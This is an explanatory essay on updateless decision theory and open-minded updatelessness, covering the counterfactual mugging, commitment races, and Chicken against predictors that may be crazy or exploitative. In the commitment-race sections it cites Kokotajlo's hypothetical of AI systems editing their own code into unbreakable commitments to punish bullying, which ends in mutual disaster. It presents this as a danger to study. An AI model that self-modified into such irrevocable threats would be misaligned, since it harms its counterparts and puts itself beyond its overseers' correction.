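# Open-minded updatelessness: commitment with a prior that can be revised

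## What does an updateless agent commit to?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will bring about. On the usual account, the agent revises its probabilities as evidence comes in and always takes the action with the highest expected value given everything it has observed. Such an agent is called updateful. Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a family of theories in which the agent instead chooses a complete plan before it learns which situation it is in, and carries out that plan even when its later knowledge makes a step look like a loss. Open-minded updatelessness is a more recent attempt to keep the advantages of this approach while letting the agent revise its prior, the probabilities it used to choose the plan, when that prior proves defective.

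### The counterfactual mugging

The best-known case for updatelessness comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), given here with somewhat smaller sums. A predictor, which can foresee how the agent would act, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100 and gives nothing back. On tails, it works out whether the agent would have paid on heads, and gives the agent $1,000 if so and nothing otherwise. The agent knows these terms and has good reason to trust them. The coin has landed heads, and the predictor asks for the money.

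The agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigned before the observation in question, here one half to heads and one half to tails. A policy specifies what the agent does after each possible observation. The agent has a decision to make only on heads, so there are two policies, paying and refusing. Judging them ex ante means judging them from the prior, before the agent learns how the coin fell. Ex ante, paying is worth ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $1,000 = $450, and refusing is worth nothing.

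An updateful agent that has seen heads assigns probability 1 to heads and probability 0 to the branch with the $1,000. Paying costs it $100 and refusing costs nothing, so it refuses. Both agents do the arithmetic correctly and differ only over which probabilities to use.

Nesov's own version has a $10,000 prize, which makes paying worth $4,950 ex ante, and it rules out two reasons for an updateful agent to pay. The agent will never meet the predictor again, so it has no reputation to protect. It also hears of the game only after the toss. Had it heard earlier, even an updateful agent would have wanted to sign a contract with a third party that would cost it $1,000 if it refused to pay.

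The predictor need not be perfect. Suppose it is right with probability *q*. An agent that pays then expects 500*q* − 50 dollars and an agent that refuses expects 500(1 − *q*), so paying is better whenever *q* exceeds 0.55. With Nesov's larger prize the threshold falls to 0.505, barely better than chance. The verdict also depends on the prior. If the agent starts out giving heads probability *h* and the predictor is perfect, paying is worth 1,000 − 1,100*h* dollars, which is positive only when *h* is below 10/11. An updateless agent that starts out 95 per cent confident of heads refuses, because it would expect to lose $45 by paying. So an updateless agent does not always pay, and a mistaken prior can lead it to a mistaken policy.

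One complaint about the updateful agent is that it is dynamically inconsistent. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the web forum where most of this work appeared, defines an agent as dynamically inconsistent if there are cases where, offered the chance to commit early, it strictly prefers a different choice from the one it would make in the moment. The entry compares such agents to people who discount the future too steeply. Such a person may be indifferent between $100 in one week and $200 in two, and yet much prefer $200 in a year and a week to $100 in a year. That preference for waiting will disappear once the payments are only a week or two away. The updateful agent in the mugging changes its mind in a similar way, but because of evidence rather than the passage of time.

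Academic philosophers had made the obvious reply before the forum took up the subject. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne presented cases in which standard decision theory leads agents who cannot bind themselves into disastrous sequences of actions. They argued that if a rule leads to disaster only for such agents, the disaster does not count against the rule. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2009) argues that this claim has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and that philosophers should reject it. The dispute matters here because the counterfactual mugging is a case of this kind, in which the updateful agent would have taken the $450 bet if someone had sold it a contract in time. Updatelessness also has a drawback. In *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, Julian Stastny (2023) points out that choosing the updateless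 action over the updateful one means, to a first approximation, doing something bad by one's current lights. Someone who is not already an updateless agent therefore needs a reason to become one.

### Learning without re-choosing

Despite its name, an updateless agent still uses evidence. If it sees a coin land heads, it believes the coin landed heads. If a bystander then offers it an even bet on heads, it accepts, because "bet on heads after seeing heads" is also the best policy ex ante. Its actions can depend on its observations in as much detail as one likes, but it uses its prior to settle that dependence in advance and does not reconsider it after observing. It responds to what it learns as its earlier self would have wanted it to respond in that branch, so it does not need to stay ignorant to stay consistent. In most everyday decisions, updateful and updateless agents behave identically.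 They behave differently when something of value depends on what the agent would have done in a situation other than the one it is actually in.

An updateless agent chooses a whole policy rather than single actions, and the history of UDT shows why this matters. Wei Dai first described the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). In the early version, UDT 1.0, the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility according to its prior, without updating on its observations. Dai then found a flaw. Suppose someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice between $10 and $20, but pays nothing if the agent would have chosen differently on seeing the other face. A UDT 1.0 agent treats its choice on the other face as something to estimate. If it thinks it would take the $10 there with probability *r*, then taking $10 is worth 10*r* and taking $20 is worth 20(1 −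 *r*), so it takes $10 whenever *r* is above two thirds. In the revised version, UDT 1.1, the agent ranks complete mappings from observations to actions and acts on the best one. Taking $20 whatever the coin shows is worth $20, more than any other policy, so the agent takes $20.

Updatelessness is also a narrower idea than UDT. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) treats it as a mode of planning, and UDT as a particular theory that adopts this mode. To rank policies, an agent also needs an account of what would follow if it adopted each of them, which updatelessness does not provide. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what a choice would cause, while evidential decision theory (EDT) counts whatever the choice would be evidence for. Under EDT, a player in a prisoner's dilemma may cooperate because a similar opponent will probably do the same. Dai built UDT along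 evidential lines, but one can combine updateless planning with either account. A full theory also needs, among other things, a way to handle uncertainty about mathematics and about the agent's own future behaviour, and researchers have not settled how to supply these.

### Time 0

A policy is best ex ante only relative to the epistemic standpoint of a particular moment, which Macé and colleagues call time 0. In the mugging, time 0 is before the toss. If it were just after the coin landed heads, the prior would give heads probability 1, the value of paying would drop from $450 to −$100, and an updateless agent would keep its money, as an agent that updates does.

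This is a problem for the most natural way of becoming updateless, in which an updateful agent notices that commitments are useful and resolves to act from now on as it would have wanted to commit itself to act. Stastny observes that such a resolution gives the agent no reason to pay if the mugging happened before the agent made it. The agent's original decision theory also matters. Suppose the predictor made its prediction before the resolution, and the mugging comes afterwards. An agent that began with CDT will not pay, because its resolution cannot have caused a prediction that already existed. An agent that began with EDT can still conclude that it should pay, because its resolution is evidence of what the predictor foresaw.

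A commitment made too late can't influence what other agents have already done. In the wiki entry's example, Alice threatens to hunt down and beat Bob if he steals from her. If Bob believes her and rarely steals from people who would retaliate, being such a person has little downside for Alice. If she resolves to retaliate only after the theft, her resolve can't deter that theft, and she is left only with the harm of carrying it out. But the earlier an agent commits, the less it has had time to learn and think through, and the worse the prior from which it selects its policy. An agent with plenty of time could balance these two considerations, but other agents may not give it that time.

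Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes how this happens. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. The one who swerves loses, and if neither swerves, both crash. The first driver to throw the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other can then only swerve or die. Kokotajlo argues that the same holds for threats, for dividing a pie, and for any dealings among what he calls consequentialists, meaning agents who choose solely by the expected consequences of their actions, regardless of how their options came about. Such agents give in to commitments they have learned of, so each gains by committing before it learns of the others' commitments, which creates a commitment race. Kokotajlo notes that being first depends on how much each party has learned about the other when it chooses, not on clock time, so an agent that merely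 predicts its rival's threat by reasoning may already be behind. Becoming updateless is attractive in such a race because, in his words, it is "like making a bunch of commitments all at once".

Each party therefore commits sooner than would otherwise be wise, and the results can be terrible for all of them. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then alter themselves to punish heavily anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are respectable standards of fairness. The Nash solution maximises the product of the parties' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. Suppose the two systems are dividing $100 and the second has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives them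 $50 each, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first about $67 and the second about $33. If the first holds to Kalai–Smorodinsky and the second to Nash, the first demands $67 and the second $50. Each then regards the other's demand as bullying and has already committed to punishing it.

Kokotajlo argues that even an intelligent system might make a commitment that human readers can see would be disastrous, because the pressure to commit early is a pressure to commit before it is clever enough to see the danger. Ruinous threats are fairly rare among people, but he replies that a person can hardly make a lifelong, unbreakable commitment at will, whereas an AI system might do so by editing its code. He does not claim to be certain that the problem is a large one, but he reports that when he first learned about updatelessness he resolved to be updateless from then on, and that he is now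 glad he had no way to really commit to anything.

### Uncertainty and unawareness

A prior can be poor because it assigns the wrong probability to something or because it leaves that thing out entirely. Macé and colleagues illustrate the second case with a player who discovers a crucial rule of a board game midgame. Suppose a chess beginner has never heard that a pawn reaching the far side of the board can become a queen. The beginner assigns no probability to promotion, not even a low one, so no plan for the game, however thorough, includes a response to it. By contrast, a player who wonders whether the opponent has noticed a weak bishop can put a probability on that and plan for both cases.

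Ordinary updating moves probability among possibilities the agent has already conceived of. When the agent conceives of a new possibility, which philosophers call awareness growth, no rule for redistributing probability among the old ones determines how much the new one should get. An updateless agent has the further difficulty that it was relying on its policy being complete, when the policy covered only what the agent could think of at time 0. In a commitment race, that may be very little. For example, a system that has never thought of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution cannot have allowed for a counterpart that insists on it.

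A reply to Nesov's post varies the mugging by adding a second predictor who rewards the opposite disposition. With the smaller sums used here, this predictor gives $1,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay in the original game. Suppose the prior gives probability *p* to meeting the second predictor and 1 − *p* to meeting the first. Paying is then worth 450(1 − *p*) ex ante and refusing is worth 1,000*p*, so refusing is better if *p* exceeds 9/29, or about 0.31. An agent that was uncertain about the second predictor from the start has already taken this into account in choosing its policy. Now consider an agent that had never conceived of such a predictor. It adopted the policy of paying, and the possibility occurs to it only after the coin has landed heads. On reflection, it thinks it should have given the second predictor a probability of one half from the beginning, in which case paying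 was worth $225 and refusing $500.

The updateless agent's policy tells it to pay. An updateful agent would refuse because the coin has already landed, but an updateless agent rejects that reason. Its own reason to refuse is that it chose the policy from a prior that left something out. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a short LessWrong entry by the decision theorist Abram Demski, describes the aim as allowing some changes in probabilities "without fully updating on evidence", because UDT as it stands does not, in some senses, learn. The whole proposal depends on whether a stable position of this sort exists. An agent that never revises its prior stays committed to policies that ignore whatever it failed to think of at time 0, while one that revises too readily may find a new consideration that excuses it from paying each time a commitment falls due.

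## How does an open-minded agent revise its commitment?

Macé and colleagues look for a stable position by distinguishing two things that can happen after an agent chooses a policy. If the agent learns which of the situations it planned for is the actual one, it should keep the policy. If it conceives of a situation it never planned for, it should work out what it ought to have committed to at time 0 and do that from now on. So the agent in the counterfactual mugging still pays when it sees heads, but it has to reconsider its prior if it first thinks of the second predictor, who rewards people who refuse, after the toss.

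The alternative is to be closed-minded, which means ignoring awareness growth and keeping the current plan. This makes the agent dynamically consistent. It pays the $100 even if it now thinks that refusing was the better policy all along. Sometimes the plan gives no guidance because it calls for an impossible action. For example, a chess beginner who is in check might plan to castle, then learn that castling while in check is illegal. Macé and colleagues do not think this matters much, because the agent could follow the nearest possible policy, or be open-minded only on those occasions. Their main objection is that closed-mindedness ties an agent to a prior that the agent knows is missing something important.

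### Open-minded priors and available policies

An agent's awareness state is the set of propositions it is currently aware of. Macé and colleagues define an agent as having *open-minded priors* if, whenever its awareness grows, it replaces its prior with the one it now thinks it should have assigned at time 0 over its current awareness state. Its earlier self lacked the concepts to assign this prior, so "should" refers to some standard for setting priors, which the agent reapplies to the longer list of possibilities. For example, the principle of indifference gives every possibility on the list the same probability. Under this standard, an agent that had considered one type of opponent and then thought of a second would give each a prior of one half. Macé and colleagues offer this as an unrealistic illustration and leave open which standard an agent ought to use.

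*Ex-ante optimal open-minded updatelessness*, or EA-OMU, adds a rule for acting. An agent is EA-OMU up to a certain point in its history if, each time its awareness grew, it had open-minded priors and began to follow the best available policy, judged as if from time 0. A policy is available if it prescribes what the agent has done so far. The definition covers only the agent's history up to that point, because the agent might later bind itself to a fixed policy.

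Availability matters when the agent has already acted on its old policy. Suppose the predictor in the mugging collects the $100 in two instalments of $50, and on tails rewards only agents who would have paid both. The agent pays the first instalment and then thinks of the second predictor, who gives $1,000 to anyone who would have paid nothing. If the agent again settles on a prior of one half for this predictor, refusing from the start was the best policy, but that policy is no longer available. Of the two remaining policies, paying in full is worth $225 and stopping after the first instalment is worth −$12.50, so the agent pays the second $50. If it had thought of the second predictor before paying anything, it would have refused.

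Philosophers already had a rule much like this one. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham constructs a *cohesive decision theory* to show that an agent can avoid disastrous sequences of choices without being able to bind itself. The agent ranks complete strategies using its initial credences (its earliest probabilities) and initial utilities, then performs the act that the best strategy prescribes. It does what it would have bound itself to do, without needing willpower or an earlier commitment. Taken literally, the theory is closed-minded, because an agent's initial credences cover only what it could think of at the start. If we replace them with the initial credences the agent should have had, the result is very close to EA-OMU.

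The case for making that substitution resembles an argument about ordinary belief. In *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, Meacham considers someone who responds wrongly to one piece of evidence and then receives another. If she updates her faulty credences on the new evidence, she carries the mistake forward. It seems better for her to adopt the credences she would have had without the mistake. She can do that by starting each time from an ur-prior, which on one reading is the set of credences she should have had with no evidence. An open-minded agent similarly treats an omission from its prior as a fault it can still correct.

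### Why this is different from updating

Macé and colleagues stress that by revising a prior they do not mean conditioning. Under conditioning, the usual Bayesian rule, an agent that learns E gives every proposition the probability it previously had given E. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, describe a filmgoer who wonders whether tonight's film will be French or German, and whether it will be a thriller or a comedy. If it occurs to her that the language might be hard or easy to follow, her old possibilities split into finer ones. If it occurs to her that the film might be a drama, she gains a new possibility. In neither case has she learned that a proposition she had already considered is true. Before she thought of dramas, she was certain that the film would be a thriller or a comedy. Conditioning never lowers a certainty, so it would keep the probability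 of a drama at zero.

People easily confuse the two processes because one event can both supply evidence and prompt a new idea. Macé and colleagues took their term from the "open-minded Bayesianism" of Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), whose *New theory about old evidence* describes a food inspector testing dishes at a restaurant. She assumes that each dish has a 1 per cent chance of being infected if the kitchen is careful and a 20 per cent chance if it is careless. She tests five dishes, and all five come up positive. If she began by thinking the two kinds of kitchen equally likely, she should now think carelessness 3.2 million times as likely as care. But the result also makes her think of a new possibility, that her test strips are contaminated and would react to anything.

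Suppose she revises her prior because she decides she should have given contaminated strips a probability of one in a thousand. If she then conditions on the five positive tests, the probability of contamination rises to about 86 per cent. An ordinary Bayesian would revise the prior, condition on the tests, and act on the 86 per cent. An open-minded updateless agent may also believe the 86 per cent, but it ranks its policies using the revised prior of one in a thousand. It uses the test results to identify which branch of its policy it is in.

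If the agent incorporated the evidence into its new prior, it would lose the benefits of being updateless. The definition prevents this by requiring the new prior to be the one the agent should have had at time 0, before the evidence came in.

### Chicken against a predictor

Macé and colleagues develop the proposal through a game of Chicken in which a predictor moves first and Alice sees its move before making her own. The predictor foresees Alice's policy perfectly and chooses whichever move is better for itself given that policy. Alice's payoff is 0 if the predictor swerves and she dares, −1 if it dares and she swerves, −10 if both dare and crash, and between −1 and 0 if both swerve.

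Two letters describe Alice's policy. The first is what she does if the predictor swerves, and the second is what she does if it dares. Under *dd* she always dares, and under *ds* she does the opposite of the predictor. If the predictor foresees *ds*, it dares because Alice will swerve, and she gets −1. If it foresees *dd*, it swerves to avoid a crash, and she gets 0. The other two policies are no better than *dd*. If she would always swerve (*ss*), the predictor dares and she gets −1. If she would swerve only when it swerves (*sd*), both swerve and she gives up the win.

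An updateful Alice can't get the payoff of 0. Once the predictor has dared, she loses 1 by swerving and 10 by daring, so she swerves, and the predictor dares because it knows she will. If an updateless Alice would really go through with the crash, the predictor doesn't dare, so she never has to crash. The predictor moves first, but it bases its move on a forecast of her policy, so her policy affects what it does. Alice can rely on this on evidential grounds, though Macé and colleagues do not tie the example to one underlying decision theory.

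They then add a second type of predictor, which they call crazy, and which dares whatever Alice's policy is. The label also covers a predictor that dares by accident, one that wrongly expects Alice to swerve, and one that has evolved a taste for crashes. Let *p* be Alice's prior probability for the crazy type, and 1 − *p* her prior for the normal one. Under *dd* she gets 0 against the normal type and −10 against the crazy type, so the policy is worth −10*p*. Under *ds* both types dare and she swerves, so the policy is worth −1 whatever *p* is. Swerving when dared is therefore the better policy if *p* is above 1/10. The threshold depends on how bad the crash is. If her payoff from a crash were −100 instead of −10, she should plan to swerve if *p* is above 1/100.

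Suppose Alice has known about both types from the start, gives the crazy one a prior of 0.02, and adopts *dd*. Then the predictor dares. A normal predictor would have foreseen *dd* and swerved, so Alice now knows that she faces the crazy type and that daring means a crash. The updateless Alice dares anyway and loses 10. She does so for the same reason that the agent pays after seeing heads. Her willingness to crash here makes normal predictors swerve in the other 98 per cent of cases, and she judges the policy by the prior, under which its expected value is −0.2 against −1.

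What she learns from a dare also depends on her own policy. If she had adopted *ds*, both types would have dared, and her probability for the crazy type after seeing a dare would have stayed at *p*. Under *dd*, that probability is 1.

### When the crazy predictor has not occurred to her

Now suppose Alice begins the game unaware of the crazy type. She has thought only of normal predictors, so *dd* looks to her like a guaranteed 0, and she expects never to see a dare. If she does see one, she cannot condition her old prior on it, because that prior gave the event probability zero. Macé and colleagues assume that she then realizes the predictor might be crazy.

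In standard decision theory, what the agent has observed and done so far fixes its history. Here the history must also include what the agent is aware of, which gives Alice three possible histories instead of two:

- *h1*: the predictor has swerved, and she is aware only of the normal type.
- *h2*: the predictor has dared, and she is aware only of the normal type.
- *h3*: the predictor has dared, and she is aware of both types.

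Alice never reaches *h2*, because being dared always makes her aware of the crazy type. The model includes *h2* because it is the situation she imagines at the start, when she is not yet aware of that type and considers what she would do if dared.

The formal apparatus for this comes from game theory. *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2009) represents a game by a family of trees, one for each view of the game that a player might hold, instead of the usual single tree. A player at some point in the full tree may think she is at a point in a smaller tree, which "misses aspects of which the agent is unaware" (*Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness*, 2025). In Alice's case, the full tree contains both types of predictor and the smaller one contains only the normal type. She keeps thinking in the smaller tree if the predictor swerves, and moves to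 the full one if it dares.

Heifetz and colleagues point out that a player in such a game may not have her full strategy available at the beginning, since it may cover situations she cannot yet conceive of. Alice's policy has three letters, one for each history. At the start she can choose the letters for *h1* and *h2*. She can choose the third only when she reaches *h3*, which leaves her with either *ddd*, daring throughout, or *dds*, swerving once the crazy type has occurred to her. But the predictor is aware of everything from the outset, so it can foresee the third letter before Alice can even formulate the choice.

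At *h3* an EA-OMU Alice asks what prior *p* she should have given the crazy type at time 0. She has made no move yet, so both policies are available. *ddd* is worth −10*p* and *dds* is worth −1, so she swerves if *p* is above 1/10. If it is below 1/10, she dares, as a closed-minded Alice would. She changes course only when the possibility she overlooked was likely enough, judged from time 0, that she should have planned for it. The dare itself is not her reason for swerving, since with *p* at 0.02 she faces the same dare and the same certain crash but does not swerve.

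Being unaware of a state of the world and giving it probability zero can lead to opposite choices. Heifetz and colleagues describe a decision maker who must choose between two policies on an expert's advice. The first policy suits the first of two states, and the second policy suits the second. Both people lose 1 if she picks the wrong policy, and the expert loses a further 10 if he gives false advice. If she has never conceived of the second state and the expert recommends the second policy, she can only conclude that he has accepted a loss of 10 to mislead her for no reason, so she sticks with the first. If she knows of the second state but had given it probability zero, the same recommendation makes sense only if that state is the actual one, so she switches.

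They add a case in which the surprising advice makes the decision maker think of a possibility that is not the true one. She imagines a state in which the expert's interests oppose hers, and so keeps to the first policy. Alice could make the same kind of mistake. As Macé and colleagues note, when she sees the predictor dare, she might instead suppose that it really swerved and her senses deceived her. Daring does her no harm if that is what happened, so this hypothesis gives her no reason to abandon *ddd*, however probable she thinks it is. The same observation can therefore lead her to swerve or to dare, depending on which hypothesis it prompts. EA-OMU specifies what to do with a new hypothesis but does not ensure that the right one occurs to her.

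Alice could try to protect herself in advance by reserving some probability for possibilities she has not thought of. Wenmackers and Romeijn include such a catch-all hypothesis in their framework, defined as the denial of every explicit hypothesis. If Alice suspected that the catch-all included opponents who cannot be deterred, she might plan to swerve from the beginning. But the catch-all has no content beyond denying the explicit hypotheses, so she would be guessing how such opponents respond to her policy and how badly she would fare against them. And once she thought of the crazy predictor specifically, she would still have to choose whether to judge her policy by the old prior, which covered this type only through the catch-all, or by a new one that includes it explicitly.

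### What the revision is worth

The table gives the value of each kind of agent's behaviour for two values of *p*, the prior probability that Alice should, on reflection, have assigned to the crazy type. Macé and colleagues state the payoffs and the threshold in their post. The figures for 0.02 and 0.3 are calculated from those payoffs and do not appear there.

| Agent | Response to a dare | Value at *p* = 0.02 | Value at *p* = 0.3 |
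|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | Always dares | −0.2 | −3 |
| Updateful | Always swerves | −1 | −1 |
| Open-minded (EA-OMU) | Dares at 0.02, swerves at 0.3 | −0.2 | −1 |
| Updateless, aware of both types from time 0 | Dares at 0.02, swerves at 0.3 | −0.2 | −1 |

The last two rows are identical, which is the main point in EA-OMU's favour. In this game, an agent that starts out unaware of the crazy type does as well as one that committed early with full awareness, provided that it thinks of the type in time and gives it the prior that a fully aware agent would have given it. A commitment race makes it hard to both commit early and be fully aware.

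Open-minded Alice does better than updateful Alice only when *p* is below 1/10. Her gain is then 1 − 10*p*, which is 0.8 at *p* = 0.02 and can never exceed 1. Above 1/10 the two behave identically. She does better than closed-minded Alice only when *p* is above 1/10, and then by 10*p* − 1, which is 2 at *p* = 0.3 and would reach 9 if every predictor were crazy. She never does better than both, but she does as well as the better of the two whatever *p* turns out to be, without having to decide in advance which of them to imitate.

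All these values are calculated with the revised prior, so they assume that Alice revises well. Suppose she settles on 0.3 when only one predictor in fifty is crazy. She then swerves whenever she meets a dare, and the normal predictors foresee this and dare. On average she gets −1, while a closed-minded Alice who had never reconsidered would get −0.2. The normal predictors also profit from daring in order to trigger her revision. Macé and colleagues call this exploitation and define a second version of the theory, UE-OMU, that rules out any revision of this kind.

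They concede that a predictor who dares no matter what is probably rare, and say that the crazy type stands in for a more plausible counterpart, one who has already committed itself on grounds of fairness that the agent has not thought of. The same arithmetic applies to the two AI systems that divide $100 by rival standards of fairness. One system can use no more than $50 and has resolved to accept nothing less. A normal counterpart that foresees this resolve will concede the $50, and one that foresees weakness will hold out and leave the system about $33. Now the system thinks, for the first time, of a counterpart that insists on the Kalai–Smorodinsky division and would rather have no deal than give up more than $33. Let *q* be the prior the system should have given to such counterparts. If failure to agree leaves it with nothing, standing firm is worth 50(1 − *q*) dollars and being willing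 to take $33 is worth $33, so it should stand firm unless *q* is above about one third. If failure also brings a punishment equivalent to losing $100, as in Kokotajlo's story, standing firm is worth 50 − 150*q* dollars, and the system should give way once *q* passes about one ninth.

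## Can others exploit its willingness to revise?

A normal predictor can exploit an open-minded Alice whenever her revised prior for the crazy type would be above 1/10. It foresees that a dare will make her think of the crazy type and that she will then swerve. So it dares, and she gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have deterred it and got 0. The open-minded Alice can't tell from the dare which type she faces, since both types dare against an agent who will swerve.

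Macé and colleagues call an agent *awareness growth-exploitable* if its rule for choosing policies has a certain weakness. There must be some decision problem, some priors and some type of adversary for which both of these hold:

1. The adversary's best policy increases the agent's awareness.
2. Against that adversary, the policies that are best for the agent after its awareness grows yield strictly less than the policies that were best before. The agent evaluates both from its new awareness state.

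Chicken meets both conditions when Alice's revised prior is above 1/10. The normal predictor's best move makes her aware of the crazy type. Daring throughout (*ddd*) would have given her 0 against this predictor, but the policy she now prefers (*dds*, swerving once the crazy type has occurred to her) gives her −1. The second condition covers only the agent's results against the exploiting type, not its gains against other types.

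### Why optimality and unexploitability conflict

Ideally, a rule would always pick the policy that is best ex ante by the agent's revised prior, and nobody could exploit it in this way. Macé and colleagues argue that no rule can guarantee both, and sketch the reason in a footnote. An adversary can sometimes benefit by making the agent aware of a fact that changes its mind about the best policy. Changing its mind harms the agent in the worlds where the adversary does this, but it is optimal ex ante, across all possible worlds.

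These conditions are compatible. Call the agent's original policy A and the policy it prefers after its awareness grows B. Against the adversary, B does worse than A by an amount *L*. Against the other counterparts, to whom the agent gives a revised prior of *p*, B does better by an amount *G*. Switching from A to B therefore changes the ex ante value by *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*. If *L* is positive and *pG* exceeds (1 − *p*)*L*, the switch is harmful against the adversary but worthwhile overall, so an ex ante optimal agent must choose B, which leaves it exploitable.

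In Chicken, *L* is 1, and *G* is 9 because Alice loses 1 by swerving against the crazy type and 10 by daring. She should switch if 9*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which gives the familiar threshold of 1/10. Below it, both requirements favour *ddd*, so they don't conflict.

### Refusing to be exploited

An agent using UE-OMU, the unexploitable version of open-minded updatelessness, accepts the same policies as an EA-OMU agent unless revising would make it exploitable. In that case it accepts only the policies that were acceptable before its awareness grew, and so gives up optimality.

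This is less rigid than being closed-minded. After the toss in the counterfactual mugging, the agent may think of a second predictor who rewards refusal. Nobody gave it the idea in order to profit, so a UE-OMU agent can revise and refuse to pay, whereas a closed-minded one pays. In Chicken, though, the two behave the same way, because the normal predictor would profit from Alice's revision. She must keep to *ddd* and dare even after the crazy type has occurred to her.

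Macé and colleagues think this "unduly privileges avoiding exploitation". By Alice's own revised prior, *ddd* is the worse policy, and she can't dismiss this as a remote worry, because she becomes aware of crazy predictors by meeting one. If she endorses her new prior and refuses any policy that is suboptimal ex ante, she has to accept that some counterparts will exploit her.

The numbers support them, as long as the prior is right. At *p* = 0.3, swerving lowers Alice's expected payoff by 0.7 because of normal predictors and raises it by 2.7 because of crazy ones. UE-OMU forbids her to swerve whatever the proportion of crazy predictors. If 99 predictors in 100 were crazy, it would still have her dare, at an average loss of 9.9, to stop the remaining one from gaining at her expense.

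But this treats the proportion of crazy predictors as fixed, when it may depend on how Alice responds to them. *The Commitment Races problem* notes that even an agent who cares only about consequences will refuse to hand a bully its lunch money if giving in would invite more bullying. Suppose 4 per cent of predictors would dare whatever anyone did, and another 26 per cent have committed to daring because they predict that agents like Alice will swerve. If she counts all 30 per cent as crazy, daring looks worth −3, so she swerves and gets −1. But if she were an agent who dares, the 26 per cent would have had no reason to commit, and daring would be worth −0.4. Swerving is worth the loss against normal predictors when it avoids crashes with predictors who would have been crazy anyway, but not when it avoids crashes with predictors who became crazy to take advantage of her swerving.

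EA-OMU can in principle account for this, since it ranks policies by the outcomes that would follow from each. Alice would have to estimate how many predictors would be crazy under each of her policies, instead of using one estimate for all of them.

### Does a revocable commitment give up value?

In the comments below the post, one reader objected that any mechanism for revoking a commitment gives up value in the ordinary game of Chicken, because an opponent who commits in the meantime will make Alice back out. The reader thought that only an irrational opponent could make revocability worthwhile, and that adding one changes the game completely. Alice should then, in the reader's view, simply estimate how many opponents are of each kind and decide whether to commit.

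The reply was that Alice may lose value to exploiters, but she loses no expected value according to the prior she now thinks she should have had. Crazy opponents also need not be irrational, since the label includes those who like crashes.

The objector also appealed to the principle that an agent cannot expect its evidence to push its probabilities in a particular direction. If Alice expects to end up believing more strongly in crazy opponents, she should believe in them more strongly already. This does not apply if Alice has never conceived of such opponents, because she then has no probability for them that she could expect to rise. The objector's last point, that what Alice actually receives depends on the real proportion of crazy opponents, is harder to dismiss.

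Kokotajlo, who wrote *The Commitment Races problem*, raised a different worry in the same discussion. Agents who keep revising their priors can influence each other's priors. By acting crazy in an unexpected way, an agent can make others include that behaviour in their priors, perhaps with a substantial probability, and conform to the incentives it has created. Agents would then race to commit to strange strategies, which is the problem open-mindedness was supposed to relieve. He asked how this was any less objectionable than ordinary exploitability, in which someone learns that you give in to threats and so threatens you.

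The response was that Alice is no worse off than if she had known about the crazy type from the start. She would then have planned to swerve, and normal predictors would have taken advantage of that. Also, adversaries gain only by making her aware of things she would have wanted to know about at the start.

Kokotajlo conceded that a reconstructed prior may be harder to influence than beliefs that respond to all the evidence. If an agent has already taken a certain kind of threat into account, another example of it changes the agent's beliefs about its opponent but does not change its prior. An exploiter would therefore need new tricks. He doubted that this solved the whole problem and wanted to see how much of it remained.

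The claim about adversaries' incentives is the weakest part of the response. It holds if Alice gives each new possibility the prior it deserves. But an adversary who can choose what to bring to her attention will choose something she is likely to overrate, and it need not lie to do so. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (Artemov and Prud'homme, 2026) studies a cautious player who always picks the action with the least bad worst case. The opponent steers this player by truthfully revealing some of the moves the opponent will make later. If the two alternate and each makes *n* choices between two options, the opponent needs at most *n* disclosures to bring about any outcome it can induce at all. With ten choices each, the game has over a million possible endings, and ten disclosures are enough. These disclosures concern commitments, not possibilities the cautious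 player had never thought of, and an agent that maximises expected value would be harder to steer. Still, the result shows that a manipulator who selects what to reveal can succeed with only true information.

### When would an open-minded agent close its mind?

An open-minded agent could protect itself by committing to a fixed policy and ignoring anything it thinks of later. Macé and colleagues argue that it would want to do this only if at least one of three conditions holds.

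One drawback of staying open-minded is that it takes more computation. For example, a system might negotiate thousands of small contracts an hour and keep meeting new kinds of clause. If reconstructing its prior costs the equivalent of 5 cents each time, and one reconstruction in a hundred leads to a policy improvement worth $2, then each reconstruction is worth only 2 cents on average, so the system does better to fix its policy.

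Another fear is that the agent expects to acquire beliefs or preferences that it does not now endorse. A negotiator may know that after ten hours of talks with a persuasive opponent she will believe almost anything. An open-minded agent reconstructs its prior using its *current* judgement, so if that judgement deteriorates, the reconstructed prior does too. *Whose expected value?* (Clifton 2025) sets out a principle that requires a person's beliefs to match what she expects an ideal version of herself would believe. Under this principle, Alice has reason to defer to her later self if she expects awareness growth to bring her closer to that ideal version, but not if she expects an adversary to control the process.

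Finally, other agents treat closed-minded and open-minded agents differently, even when both would behave the same way. Suppose Alice's revised prior for the crazy type would be 0.02, so that she would dare whether or not she had closed her mind. A normal predictor with limited computing power may be able to recognise a fixed instruction to dare, but unable to work out which prior she would arrive at. It guesses that she will swerve, so it dares, and they crash. If she had closed her mind, it would have swerved.

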